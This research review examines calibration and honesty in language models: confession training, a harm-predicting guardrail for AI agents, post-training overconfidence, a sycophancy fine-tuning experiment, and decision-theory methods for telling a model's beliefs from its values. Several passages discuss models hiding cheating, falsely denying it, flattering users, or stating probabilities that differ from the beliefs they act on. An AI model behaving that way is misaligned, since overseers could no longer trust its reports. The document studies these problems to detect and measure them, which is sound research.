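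That feature makes the two outputs separate in the sense of the derivation. If a confession reduced the reward for the task, the model would have a reason to hide what it did. Barak and colleagues hypothesise that this separation will lead to very honest confessions. That depends on a grader that can recognise an honest confession. If the grader can't detect a certain kind of cheating, a false denial earns at least as much reward as the truth. The same weights also produce both the confession and the task output, so habits of concealment learned in one could carry over to the other. And a confession describes the model's own conduct, so honest confessions would not show that the model's forecasts about the world are calibrated.

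Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues have proposed building a predictor with no goals, called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories that could explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Nobody would train it to please people or to bring about any result. It would treat what people write as data about them that needs explaining, and would not assume a claim is true just because many people assert it.

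Values would come in afterwards. Bengio and colleagues suggest using the predictor as a guardrail for AI agents. It estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause serious harm, and the system blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a limit that people set. A more cautious society would lower the limit without changing the predictor. This separates the limit from the estimate more cleanly than any reward can, although people still have to define "harm" before the predictor can estimate its probability.

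A guardrail also brings back an incentive problem. Once the system blocks an action, nobody finds out whether it would have caused harm, so the forecast that led to the block can't be scored. Lovén and colleagues review earlier work that found a proper score no longer guarantees honest reports when the forecasts determine which action people take. The guarantee holds again if the decision-maker gives every action some chance of going ahead and adjusts the scores for those chances, but a system meant to stop dangerous actions would then have to let one through occasionally.

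## How much calibration does post-training cost, and why?

Post-training usually makes a model overconfident, and the measured loss of calibration depends heavily on which of the model's outputs researchers use to measure it. In the best-known case, the calibration error of GPT-4's token probabilities rose about tenfold after post-training. In a small 2026 experiment that rewarded a model for agreeing with false statements, the error hardly changed. Several of the likely causes are unrelated to values, and the published figures rarely separate them from the value-related causes.

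### Why base models tend to be calibrated

Pretraining scores a model on single tokens, not on its total confidence in a meaning, such as its combined probability for "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, examined why a base model would still be calibrated about meanings. They asked a model each question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence in that answer.

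Suppose that on some set of questions a model gives its top answer a 70% probability, counting all wordings of that answer, but the answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could improve its logarithmic score by making every wording of the answer less likely, until their total probability was 60%. The expected penalty would fall from 0.696 to 0.673. Pretraining is a very long search for improvements like this, so it should already have found one this simple. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment based only on its confidence in its top answer would improve its score.

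Applying this to real models requires assuming that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy for the network to learn. Partial proofs support this assumption. The improvement here is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to end up at each answer. That is plausible when the question is the capital of France, but much less plausible for a long maths problem, where the model reaches its answer by working through the steps.

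The theory therefore predicts calibration for base models that answer directly, but not for base models that reason at length first. It also doesn't predict calibration for models trained by reinforcement learning or DPO, because those methods don't use a proper score. These models might stay calibrated, but nothing in their training ensures it. Supervised fine-tuning uses the logarithmic score, which is proper, so it should preserve calibration on questions like those in its data.

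Value training can make a model wrong about the facts, because the logarithmic score rewards matching the training text even when the text is inaccurate. If a developer fine-tunes a model on kind letters that promise success to 40% of weak grant applicants, but only 20% of weak applicants succeed, the best-scoring model will promise success 40% of the time. It will be calibrated to the letters but overstate the applicants' chances of getting a grant.

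### What the tests found

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on Qwen, Mistral, Llama and other models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions covered trivia, hard factual recall and two levels of maths. When base models answered in a word or a sentence, nearly all were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident.

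One comparison tested a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model at three stages of training. The base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that then went through DPO, which was clearly overconfident. The theory allows for this pattern, but the scoring rule was not the only thing that changed, since the DPO version also had more training and different data.

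Reasoning at length upset calibration on maths even in base models, but in the other direction, making them underconfident. When a base model worked through grade-school problems step by step, its most common answer was almost always right, but it gave that answer in far fewer than 100% of the samples. Post-trained models often reason before they answer, so if a researcher compares one that does with a base model that answers directly, part of the difference in calibration comes from the reasoning.

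Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the theory more specifically by training small add-ons to predict a base model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. The model was usually well calibrated where the add-on predicted well, as the theory implies.

### The early measurements

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) provided the first evidence that the loss might be repairable. Its base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, although replacing the last option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse. The paper also reports a quick experiment on a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The model's token probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but a single temperature adjustment "largely fixes" the problem on three different tests.

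A temperature T divides every log-probability by T and rescales the resulting probabilities to add up to 1. On a yes-no question, this divides the log-odds by T. Kadavath and colleagues used T = 2.5, which turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.86. On such questions, a temperature keeps the probabilities in the same order, so it can't restore lost information. If this corrects the calibration, the model's probabilities were mostly inflated, like those of version A in the grant example.

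The formula for a correctness reward suggests why a temperature might restore calibration. If the original model is calibrated, the reward shifts its log-odds by (2p − 1)/β. For probabilities that are not too extreme, 2p − 1 is roughly half the log-odds, so training multiplies the log-odds by roughly 1 + 1/(2β). With β at one third, the multiplier is 2.5. Training would turn 0.7 into 0.89 and 0.9 into 0.99, and a temperature of 2.5 would bring them back to 0.69 and 0.86. A reward for being helpful and harmless follows correctness much less closely, so the temperature's success was partly luck or partly a sign of light training. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that no temperature can fix.

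Later work found that a single temperature does not correct all of the miscalibration. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, argued that RLHF shifts calibration unevenly, and trained a method that predicts a separate temperature for each token. It improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier corrections on three benchmarks.

The most quoted figures are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, the expected calibration error was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after it. OpenAI calculated the error from the token probabilities of all four options, A to D, rather than only the model's favourite, which makes the error look smaller. If a model gives its favourite a probability of 0.9 and is right 75% of the time, the gap for the favourite is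 0.15. The gaps for the other three options add up to 0.15 in the opposite direction, so the average size of the gap over all four is 0.075. The usual measure counts only the chosen answer, and might have shown about twice the published increase in GPT-4's error.

OpenAI also found that the two versions of GPT-4 did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions, so the post-trained model had not simply forgotten things. Equal accuracy does not show whether its confidence still separated the questions it got right from those it got wrong.

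Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, then found that users could get better figures from post-trained models by asking for them. They compared stated confidence with how often the model gave its most common answer in ten samples. (People often describe this as a comparison with token probabilities, but most of the companies did not make those available.) These are the results on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with Brier scores calculated after a temperature correction:

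| Model | ECE, repeated samples | ECE, stated | Brier, repeated samples | Brier, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.142 | 0.138 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.077 | 0.084 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.117 | 0.160 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.137 | 0.141 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.156 | 0.186 |

Stated confidence had the lower calibration error for all five models. After both methods were temperature-corrected, however, it had the worse Brier score for four of the five. On these questions, its advantage was mostly that its numbers were less inflated, and it seems to have carried slightly less information. Some of the difference may be in accuracy, because the two methods can pick different answers. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, stated confidence had the better corrected Brier score for every model (0.227 against 0.362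 for GPT-4).

The prompt alone made a large difference to measured calibration. On science questions, ChatGPT's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.234 when it gave one answer and 0.065 when it listed four candidates with a probability for each. The model was the same in both cases, so a high ECE from a single prompt is weak evidence of how much calibration training destroyed.

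### More recent measurements

Few later reports include a before-and-after calibration figure like OpenAI's. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model families, and they describe the GPT-4 report as an exception. The current figures therefore come mostly from outside researchers working with open models, which are smaller than the leading commercial ones.

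In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), Xiao, Hou and colleagues report that preference tuning worsened the calibration of token probabilities on multiple-choice questions across all the models and tuning methods they examined. The DPO version was the worst calibrated of those they plotted. They also distinguish models whose calibration can be restored by further fine-tuning from models that have changed too much for this to work.

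Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, measured how well uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones before and after post-training. They sampled 12 answers per question from the base and chat versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and used the spread of the answers as the measure of uncertainty. On TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.875 for the base model and 0.792 for the chat model. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it was 0.778 and 0.681. Applying a temperature correction to the final uncertainty scores would not close these gaps, because it doesn't change how the scores rank the answers.

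The chat model still had some of the information, however. When Cox and colleagues spread the 12 samples over six paraphrases of each question, its AUROC rose to 0.836 on TriviaQA and 0.731 on Natural Questions, which recovers about half of the loss. The base model gained almost nothing from the paraphrases. So the chat model's answers depended more on the exact wording of the question than the base model's did, and testing a single wording understated how much information the chat model had. The remaining half of the loss could be real damage or an effect that paraphrasing doesn't correct.

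Damani and colleagues trained a model only for correctness, which shows how stated confidence can change without any value training. The model's calibration on unfamiliar datasets was already poor before this training and got slightly worse. A base model can therefore have well-calibrated answers and still be bad at stating its confidence as a number.

### Raters and reward models prefer answers without doubt

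A reward model that scores confident answers more highly acts like the bonus for a higher number in the previous section. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that reward models used in RLHF gave higher scores to responses with high stated confidence, regardless of their quality. Models trained with RLHF became more overconfident in the numbers they stated.

The same work tested two fixes. One added explicit confidence scores to the reward model's training data, so that it learned to prefer high confidence only in good answers. The other left the reward model alone and adjusted each reward by comparing it with a running average of past rewards. Both reduced calibration error and kept performance close to that of ordinary RLHF. Since changing the reward changed the overconfidence, the reward was probably one of its causes.

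Reward models seem to penalise hedging more than they reward emphasis. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that one open reward model gave average scores of 4.03 to plain answers, 0.82 to answers with a strengthening phrase, and −1.86 to answers with a hedge. Reward models usually turn a difference in scores into a predicted probability that a rater will prefer one answer, and the gap between plain and hedged answers gives a 99.7% chance that the rater prefers the plain one. A model trained on such scores would learn to leave out "I think" even where it is only 60% sure.

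People in the same research behaved similarly, relying on plain answers 86% of the time, strengthened answers 89% of the time and hedged answers 10% of the time. Relying on an answer differs from preferring it, and ignoring a hedged answer can be sensible. But if raters reward the answers they would act on, they will rate hedged answers lower.

Changing the temperature doesn't fix overconfident wording. Even at the maximum temperature, the models in *Relying on the Unreliable* still produced expressions of certainty more readily than hedges. An answer's wording and its token probabilities can therefore need separate corrections.

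Reward models can also exaggerate raters' preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the choices of reward models with those of people on answers rewritten to be longer, vaguer, more technical, more agreeable or more list-like. When only one of two answers in the training data had jargon, raters had picked it just 54% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the reward models' choices differed from those of the majority of people more than half the time for both jargon and vagueness. The experiment didn't test expressions of confidence, but it makes it plausible that a slight preference for confident answers among raters could become a strong one in the reward model.

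### Grading that pays for guesses

Most benchmarks give "I don't know" a score of zero, the same as a wrong answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an argument by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that this makes guessing the better strategy however unsure the model is. Even an answer with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average. If a wrong answer lost w points instead, answering would raise the expected score only when p > w(1 − p), where p is the chance of being right. This means p must be above w/(1 + w), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 point and 75% for a penalty of 3.

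This changes the decision threshold without requiring any change in the model's estimates. A model could guess when it is 5% sure and state that number. But a 1-or-0 grade ignores the stated number, so nothing in the training keeps it in line with the model's estimate, and raters may be pushing it up. Readers may also take an answer without a number as a sign that the model is fairly sure. Kalai and colleagues propose scoring benchmarks so that a confident mistake loses more points than an admission of ignorance. That would raise the threshold, but only a proper scoring rule applied to the stated number would reward the model for giving the right one.

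### An answer in the model's own voice

Post-training also teaches a model to take part in a conversation, where some text belongs to the user and some to the model. Citing their own related work, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as the model's own output than when the user supplies it. Since the answer is the same, this difference in confidence depends on who appears to be speaking.

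A plausible reason is that training examples contain good answers in the model's turns and many kinds of mistakes in the user's. If so, the effect would appear even in a model trained on neutral conversations, with no kindness or harmlessness in the data. This explanation also fits Kim and Kang's earlier finding that the token probability of a fixed answer can change severalfold with the text before it.

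When Kadavath and colleagues asked a base model whether one of its own answers was true, without giving it any examples, it typically put the probability near 50% and was poorly calibrated. Its judgments improved when the prompt included several of its other answers for comparison. An evaluator who asks a model to check its own work before and after post-training might therefore find underconfidence before and overconfidence after, and much of the change could be due to the question format.

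### A reward for agreeing with wrong answers

Training a model to agree with false claims should show whether a harmful social goal damages its picture of the world. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Subramanyam Sahoo tried this on Qwen3-8B. Each training prompt contained a trivia question and a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe. The model earned 1 point for agreeing, lost 1 for disagreeing and got 0.2 for a neutral reply, with up to 0.5 more for words such as "definitely". Sahoo trained a control version with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same questions and their correct answers.

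Sahoo then gave all three versions 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and read the token probabilities of the four options.

| Version | ECE (95% interval) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.097 (0.075 to 0.126) | 55.6% |
| Fine-tuned on correct answers | 0.099 (0.081 to 0.130) | 53.9% |
| Rewarded for agreeing | 0.103 (0.082 to 0.135) | 54.9% |

The reward for agreeing raised ECE by 0.006 compared with the starting model (p = 0.38) and by 0.005 compared with the control (p = 0.41). If the training had no effect, differences at least this large would occur about 40% of the time.

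This null result does not rule out a small rise. Each interval is about 0.05 wide, so the figures fit a real rise of 0.02 as well as they fit no rise. The study would probably have detected a loss as large as GPT-4's. Sahoo estimates that confirming a rise of 0.006 would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions.

It is also unclear how sycophantic the model became. Before training, it corrected the planted mistake in two of the three prompts that Sahoo sampled. Training used GRPO with four responses per prompt, which has almost nothing to reinforce when all four responses correct the user. A rise in the training loss indicates that the model changed somewhat, and Sahoo suggests that fine-tuning directly on agreeable answers would have a much stronger effect.

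These figures might not have changed even if the training had worked. The MMLU questions didn't include a user's opinion, so a model that had learned to flatter people but kept its own estimates would have had no opinion to agree with. We would expect this null result if the training changed only the model's reports, but also if it barely worked.

A gap of 0.005 in ECE is too small to support the paper's further claim that the reward left damage that recalibration couldn't remove. After a correction fitted on 200 of the questions, ECE on the other 800 was 0.042 for the agreeable model and 0.037 for the control. It was higher, at 0.060, for the starting model, which had never been trained with the reward, and the agreeable model's ECE rose to 0.065 when the correction was fitted on 300 questions.

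### What the figures leave undecided

GPT-4's ECE could have risen because its probabilities were systematically inflated or because information was lost, and OpenAI gave no refinement figure that would distinguish the two. Kadavath and colleagues repaired calibration by adjusting the temperature, which suggests systematic inflation, while the lower AUROC that Cox and colleagues found in Llama 2 Chat suggests some loss of information. Both explanations could be right, since the models, their training and the confidence readings differed.

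The effect of the values themselves is even harder to isolate. GPT-4's post-training combined human preferences with a separate reward for refusing dangerous requests in the right style, and OpenAI published one calibration figure for the whole process. Llama 2 Chat's training also taught it a conversational format. Damani and colleagues found that rewarding correct answers can worsen calibration without any social goal, so a loss of calibration after value training doesn't show that the values caused it.

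Sahoo came closest to a controlled comparison, but his control differed from the agreeable model in training method as well as goal, so a rise in ECE could have come from reinforcement learning itself. The missing experiment would train two copies of one model with the same method, prompts and number of steps, rewarding one for something like kindness and the other for something neutral, such as the layout of the answer. It would also have to report refinement. Adding RLCR's proper score for stated confidence to both runs could test whether it preserves calibration equally well in each.

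## Can beliefs and values be told apart by watching choices?

An observer can't tell an agent's beliefs from its values by its choices alone, because different combinations of the two explain the same choices. The observer can tell them apart by controlling the stakes, if the observer knows how the agent values them, or by watching the agent succeed at a wide enough range of goals. Decision theorists worked out most of these conditions with people in mind, but the conditions apply equally to a model whose calibration has changed in training.

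### One warning, two explanations

Suppose a model monitors a chemical plant and has to decide whether to warn of a leak. Let p be its probability of a leak, C the cost of a false alarm and L the cost of missing a real leak. Warning has an expected cost of (1 − p)C and staying silent has an expected cost of pL, so the model should warn when

p > C/(C + L)

Suppose a cautious model assigns a leak a 20% probability but weights a missed leak nine times as heavily as a false alarm, so it warns whenever the probability is above 10%. A pessimistic model assigns the same leak a 60% probability and weights both errors equally, so it warns above 50%. Both models warn about this leak, so an observer can't tell from the warning alone which model produced it.

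*Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* gives a larger-scale example of the same problem. Two donors, April and Autumn, both start funding research on AI alignment. April now thinks the research has a 10% chance of saving 10 billion lives, while Autumn thinks it has a 0.001% chance of saving 100 trillion. Each expects it to save a billion lives, so they make the same donations, even though April changed a belief and Autumn changed a value.

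A tester can tell the two models apart by varying the stakes. If the tester tells both that the errors are equally bad, and both accept this, their thresholds become 0.5 and the cautious model stops warning. The tester can find each model's probability by moving the threshold until the model stops warning, which happens at 0.2 for the cautious model and 0.6 for the pessimistic one. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a medical version, in which a hidden factor determines which of two treatments works. The tester sets the probability of that factor and notes when the agent switches treatments. If the tester knows how the agent values a cure, they can infer the agent's estimates of the treatments' effects from the switching point.

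A model might not adopt the tester's costs, however, and might just add them to its own. Suppose the tester adds a penalty x for a false alarm and y for a missed leak. The model is then indifferent between warning and silence when p(L + y) = (1 − p)(C + x), which gives

x = (p/(1 − p)) × y + (p/(1 − p)) × L − C

Let C be 1 for both models. For the cautious model, the balancing penalty x is 1.25 when y is zero and rises by 0.25 for each unit of y. For the pessimistic model, it starts at 0.5 and rises by 1.5. Each slope equals the odds that the model assigns to a leak (0.2/0.8 and 0.6/0.4). C and L affect only the starting point, so the tester can work out p from two balancing points without knowing either. This assumes that a unit of penalty has the same weight in the model's choices whether or not there is a leak.

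### Recovering probabilities from bets

Frank Ramsey showed in 1926 how to measure a person's beliefs and values together from their preferences among gambles. His method begins with a proposition N that the person doesn't care about in itself, such as that a coin landed heads. Suppose the person prefers tea to coffee, but is indifferent between "tea if N, coffee if not" and "coffee if N, tea if not". Swapping the prizes makes no difference to them, so they must think N is as likely as not.

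Gambles on N can then measure the value of other things. Someone who is indifferent between a cake and an even chance of a bicycle or nothing values the cake at half a bicycle. Once the prizes have values on a common scale, bets with those prizes can measure any other belief. If a person is indifferent between a sure prize worth 2 and a bet that pays 10 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, their probability of rain is 2/10. In general, this probability is (sure prize − losing prize)/(winning prize − losing prize).

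Leonard Savage turned this approach into a full theory in 1954. In his framework, an act gives an outcome for every possible state of the world, and a person has preferences over all such acts. Someone who would rather win £10 if it rains than win £10 if it snows must think rain is more likely. Comparing bets on rain with bets on sequences of coin tosses narrows the probability of rain down to a number. Savage proved that if the preferences satisfy his axioms, exactly one set of probabilities fits them, as long as each outcome has the same value in every state.

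Robert Aumann questioned that last condition in a letter to Savage in 1971. He described a man whose wife needs an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. The man would rather bet $100 on her survival than on a coin toss, because money would mean little to him if she died. Under Savage's method, this preference would imply that he thinks she will probably live.

The problem doesn't require strong emotions. Suppose a merchant thinks good and bad harvests are equally likely, and values money only for the bread it buys. A pound buys 3 loaves after a good harvest and 2 after a bad one. These two explanations fit all the merchant's bets in pounds:

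| | Probability: good harvest | Probability: bad harvest | Value of £1: good harvest | Value of £1: bad harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The merchant's real beliefs and values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| An observer who thinks £1 has a fixed value | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The merchant's choices depend only on the product of probability and value, so raising one and lowering the other in proportion leaves the worth of every bet unchanged. A bet that pays £1 after a good harvest is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 by the merchant's figures and 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 by the observer's. A bet that pays £1 after a bad harvest is worth 1 by both. Savage's axioms require the merchant to rank prizes in the same order after either harvest, but they allow the differences in value between prizes to depend on the harvest.

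Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane made this point in 1990 with dollars and yen. When the states are different exchange rates, a person's bets in dollars yield one set of probabilities and their bets in yen yield another, even though their preferences are the same. Bets in loaves would reveal the merchant's true probabilities, but the observer would already have to know that loaves keep their value and pounds don't.

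Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler studied how this affects attempts to elicit probabilities. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012) explain in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* that the answers can depend on the rest of the person's fortune as well as the payments for answering. Suppose a homeowner believes there is a 20% chance of a flood that would halve their wealth. If an extra pound is worth twice as much to someone with half the money, the homeowner will bet on a flood at odds of 2 × 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 2, which implies a probability of one third. Small payments under the Brier score would also lead them to report one third.

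The same problem could arise with a language model if value training changed how much it values being right in different circumstances. The weak grant applicant, for example, has a 20% chance of success, or odds of 0.25. If a model believes this but values a point 2.67 times as much when the applicant succeeds as when the applicant fails, its bets imply odds of 0.25 × 2.67, or a probability of 40%. Version A also gave 40%, so we couldn't tell from bets scored in points whether the model had become more optimistic or only valued points more when the news was good.

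### Preferences that fit two sets of probabilities

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey describes an agent who ranks propositions by how good it would be to learn that each was true. His theory uses no bets or prizes. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. For an agent who prefers sun to cloud, for example, "sun or cloud" is better news the more likely sun is compared with cloud.

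The mathematician Ethan Bolker provided the theorem behind the theory, and it allows different probabilities to fit the same preferences. In this small example, one agent thinks rain is fairly likely, and the other thinks it less likely but dreads it more:

| Proposition | First agent: probability | First agent: desirability | Second agent: probability | Second agent: desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
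| Sun | 0.25 | 2 | 0.375 | 1.33 |
| Cloud | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rain | 0.25 | −2 | 0.125 | −4 |
| Sun or cloud | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.875 | 0.57 |
| Sun or rain | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cloud or rain | 0.75 | −0.67 | 0.625 | −0.80 |

Both agents rank the six propositions in the same order, including the tie between "cloud" and "sun or rain". Multiplying each proposition's probability by 1 + 0.25 × its desirability, and dividing its desirability by that same factor, converts one agent's numbers into the other's. The new probabilities still add up to 1 because the average desirability is zero.

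Any number between −0.5 and 0.5 would work here in place of 0.25, but a number outside that range would make some probabilities negative. If there were no limit to how good or how bad propositions could be, only zero would work, and the preferences would fix the probabilities. Bolker's *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* explains that either one set of probabilities fits the preferences or a whole family of rescaled versions does.

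*Subjective naturalism in decision theory* mentions unlimited utility as one way to get unique probabilities. Another is to treat judgments about which of two things is more likely as basic facts about the agent, alongside its preferences. In the weather example, this would mean asking each agent whether rain is as likely as sun. Their answers settle the matter if the agents are honest, but when a model's reports are in doubt, this method relies on the evidence the observer was trying to check.

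Richard Bradley's dissertation, *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (1997), treats the lack of unique probabilities in Jeffrey's theory as a formal statement of the general problem that observed behaviour doesn't determine what an agent believes and desires. Bradley looked for a solution in attitudes to conditional information, such as how much someone would want a picnic if it were sunny.

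*Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that two descriptions of an agent can agree on every preference without being psychologically equivalent. It rejects the view that if both descriptions fit all the agent's preferences, there is no further fact about which is right. The working definition of belief also goes beyond preferences, since a belief has to guide other answers too. The two weather agents would give different answers if asked how many rainy days to expect in a year.

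### When the agent can make mistakes

So far, the agents have always chosen what is best according to their own beliefs and values. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption, which makes the problem much worse. It describes an agent by a reward function, which represents what the agent values, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes the agent's biases, false beliefs and limited reasoning.

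"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce that behaviour. Even an observer who knew what an agent would do in every situation therefore couldn't tell from that alone what it values.

The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. They find that some absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be:

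- The agent values nothing and acts from fixed habits.
- The agent values doing exactly what it does, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent hates doing exactly what it does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code. A sensible account of a person must also specify which choices were mistakes and how large the mistakes were. Every sensible account also has an opposite of about the same length, in which the person wants the reverse of what the sensible account says and is wrong about how to get it.

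The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the sensible account could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to languages in which basic operations, such as reversing the sign of a reward, are short. Their arguments that sensible accounts are longer than absurd ones are also only qualitative. The proof that any reward fits any behaviour doesn't depend on the choice of language or on these arguments.

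In their poker example, Alice has a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards, and Bob is betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that she will probably lose. Both explanations predict the call, even though they give Alice opposite goals and opposite beliefs.

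Watching Alice in other games would help, and so would examining how she reached the decision. If she were a computer program, an observer could check whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This works only if the observer can tell what the program's variables stand for. Working that out is also the main difficulty in reading beliefs from a neural network's internals.

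Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake. People routinely make them when they judge one another. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring goals from behaviour, usually assumes that an agent chooses better options more often, with a probability proportional to the exponential of their value. On this assumption, someone who chooses tea over coffee 73% of the time values tea one unit more. Random mistakes then distort the inferred values little, but an observer would mistake a systematic error for a preference. For example, the observer would infer that someone who always underestimates how long work will take likes missing deadlines.

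A less rigid approach is to learn the agent's planner from tasks where its reward is known, and apply that planner to tasks where it isn't. For a language model, problems with clear right answers could serve as the known tasks. The observer would still have to assume that the model makes the same kinds of mistakes when it gives advice about grants as when it does arithmetic.

### Checking stated probabilities against decisions

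An observer who assumes only that a model is roughly rational can test whether its stated probabilities explain its decisions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this without knowing what the model values. The researchers ask the model for a probability in one conversation and a decision about the same case in another, and they also need to know how each case turned out.

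Their main test checks whether the decisions contain information that the stated probabilities leave out. Suppose a model gives 100 grant applications a 40% chance each, but recommends submitting only 50 of them. If those 50 succeed much more often than the others, the model's decisions reflect information that its 40% estimates don't. No roughly rational agent could really believe that all 100 have a 40% chance and still choose this way, whatever it values. Another test checks whether decisions shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises.

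Yamin and colleagues tested models on medical diagnosis tasks in four settings and found that the models' decisions contained information missing from their stated probabilities. For the strongest models, little information was missing, which is evidence that their stated probabilities capture nearly all the information they act on.

Passing both tests is not evidence that the stated numbers are the right size. Suppose version A of the grant model, which states 0.9 for strong applications and 0.4 for weak ones, really believes 0.8 and 0.2. It would still pass both tests. Its statements leave out nothing it knows about the applications, so its decisions can't add any information about them. An agent that really believed 0.9 and 0.4 could also make the same decisions if it had a higher threshold, and the method is designed to accept any probabilities that some such agent could hold.

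Yamin and colleagues also have to assume that the model's values depend on its action and on how the case turns out, but not on other details of the case. Without that assumption, an observer could explain any decision by saying that the model liked it in that case. But value training can easily make a model's values depend on such details. Suppose a model encourages novelists more than engineers with the same stated chance of success, and those novelists succeed less often. Its decisions would then help predict outcomes, and the test would suggest hidden beliefs even if the model only cared more about encouraging novelists.

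### Recovering beliefs from competence

An agent that can achieve many different goals reveals a great deal about what it knows. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an observer can reconstruct how an environment works from only the choices of an agent that is good at acting in it. The observer sets the agent's goals and sees its first action toward each one.

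Suppose a robot can try a stiff door ten times, and the door opens on 30% of tries. The observer offers the robot two goals: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The robot commits to one at the start by pressing one of two buttons. When r is 2, "more than" is the better choice, with a 62% chance. When r is 3, "at most" is better, with a 65% chance. A robot that always makes the best choice therefore switches to "at most" when r reaches 3, and the observer can infer that the door's probability of opening is between about 0.26 and 0.36. Allowing more tries would narrow this range.

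Richens and colleagues allow for an agent that isn't perfect. Let P be the real probability of some result, n the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. The error in the observer's estimate of P is then at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.075 when n is 100 and 0.024 when n is 1,000. The method is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001 and n is 1,000, the limit on the error is 0.0015, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent could be very competent overall and still badly misjudge how often a rare disaster happens.

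The theorem requires an environment with a finite number of states, fixed probabilities and a route from every state to every other. The agent has to see the full current state and never choose at random. Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the method on an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions, but the method still recovered the environment with a low average error.

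*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and can't see everything. The failure rate then has to be below one half, because an agent that picks between two goals by tossing a coin reveals nothing. Cifuentes also found that the result doesn't hold when the goals concern only what the agent observes, because the agent can then be optimal without knowing the underlying world. For example, a robot told to make a gauge show green doesn't need to know whether the tank behind the gauge is safe.

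Long tasks matter for a similar reason. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent whose goals cover only the next step can be optimal without revealing anything about the probabilities, because it only needs to know which action is best. The leak example avoids this limit because the tester can adjust the costs in small steps, so the model has to weigh its probability against a number.

### Why the two theorems don't conflict

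Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an observer can't infer an agent's values from its behaviour without knowing what mistakes it makes. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer who knows an agent's goals can infer its knowledge from its behaviour, provided the agent usually achieves those goals. The two results are consistent because this proviso rules out all the absurd explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. An agent that acts from fixed habits or tries to fail can't reliably achieve the goals an observer sets.

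| | Armstrong and Mindermann | Richens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the observer knows | The environment and the agent's complete behaviour | The goals and the agent's complete behaviour |
| What the observer assumes about competence | Nothing | A limited failure rate on many goals |
| What the observer wants to find | The agent's values and its mistakes | How the environment works |
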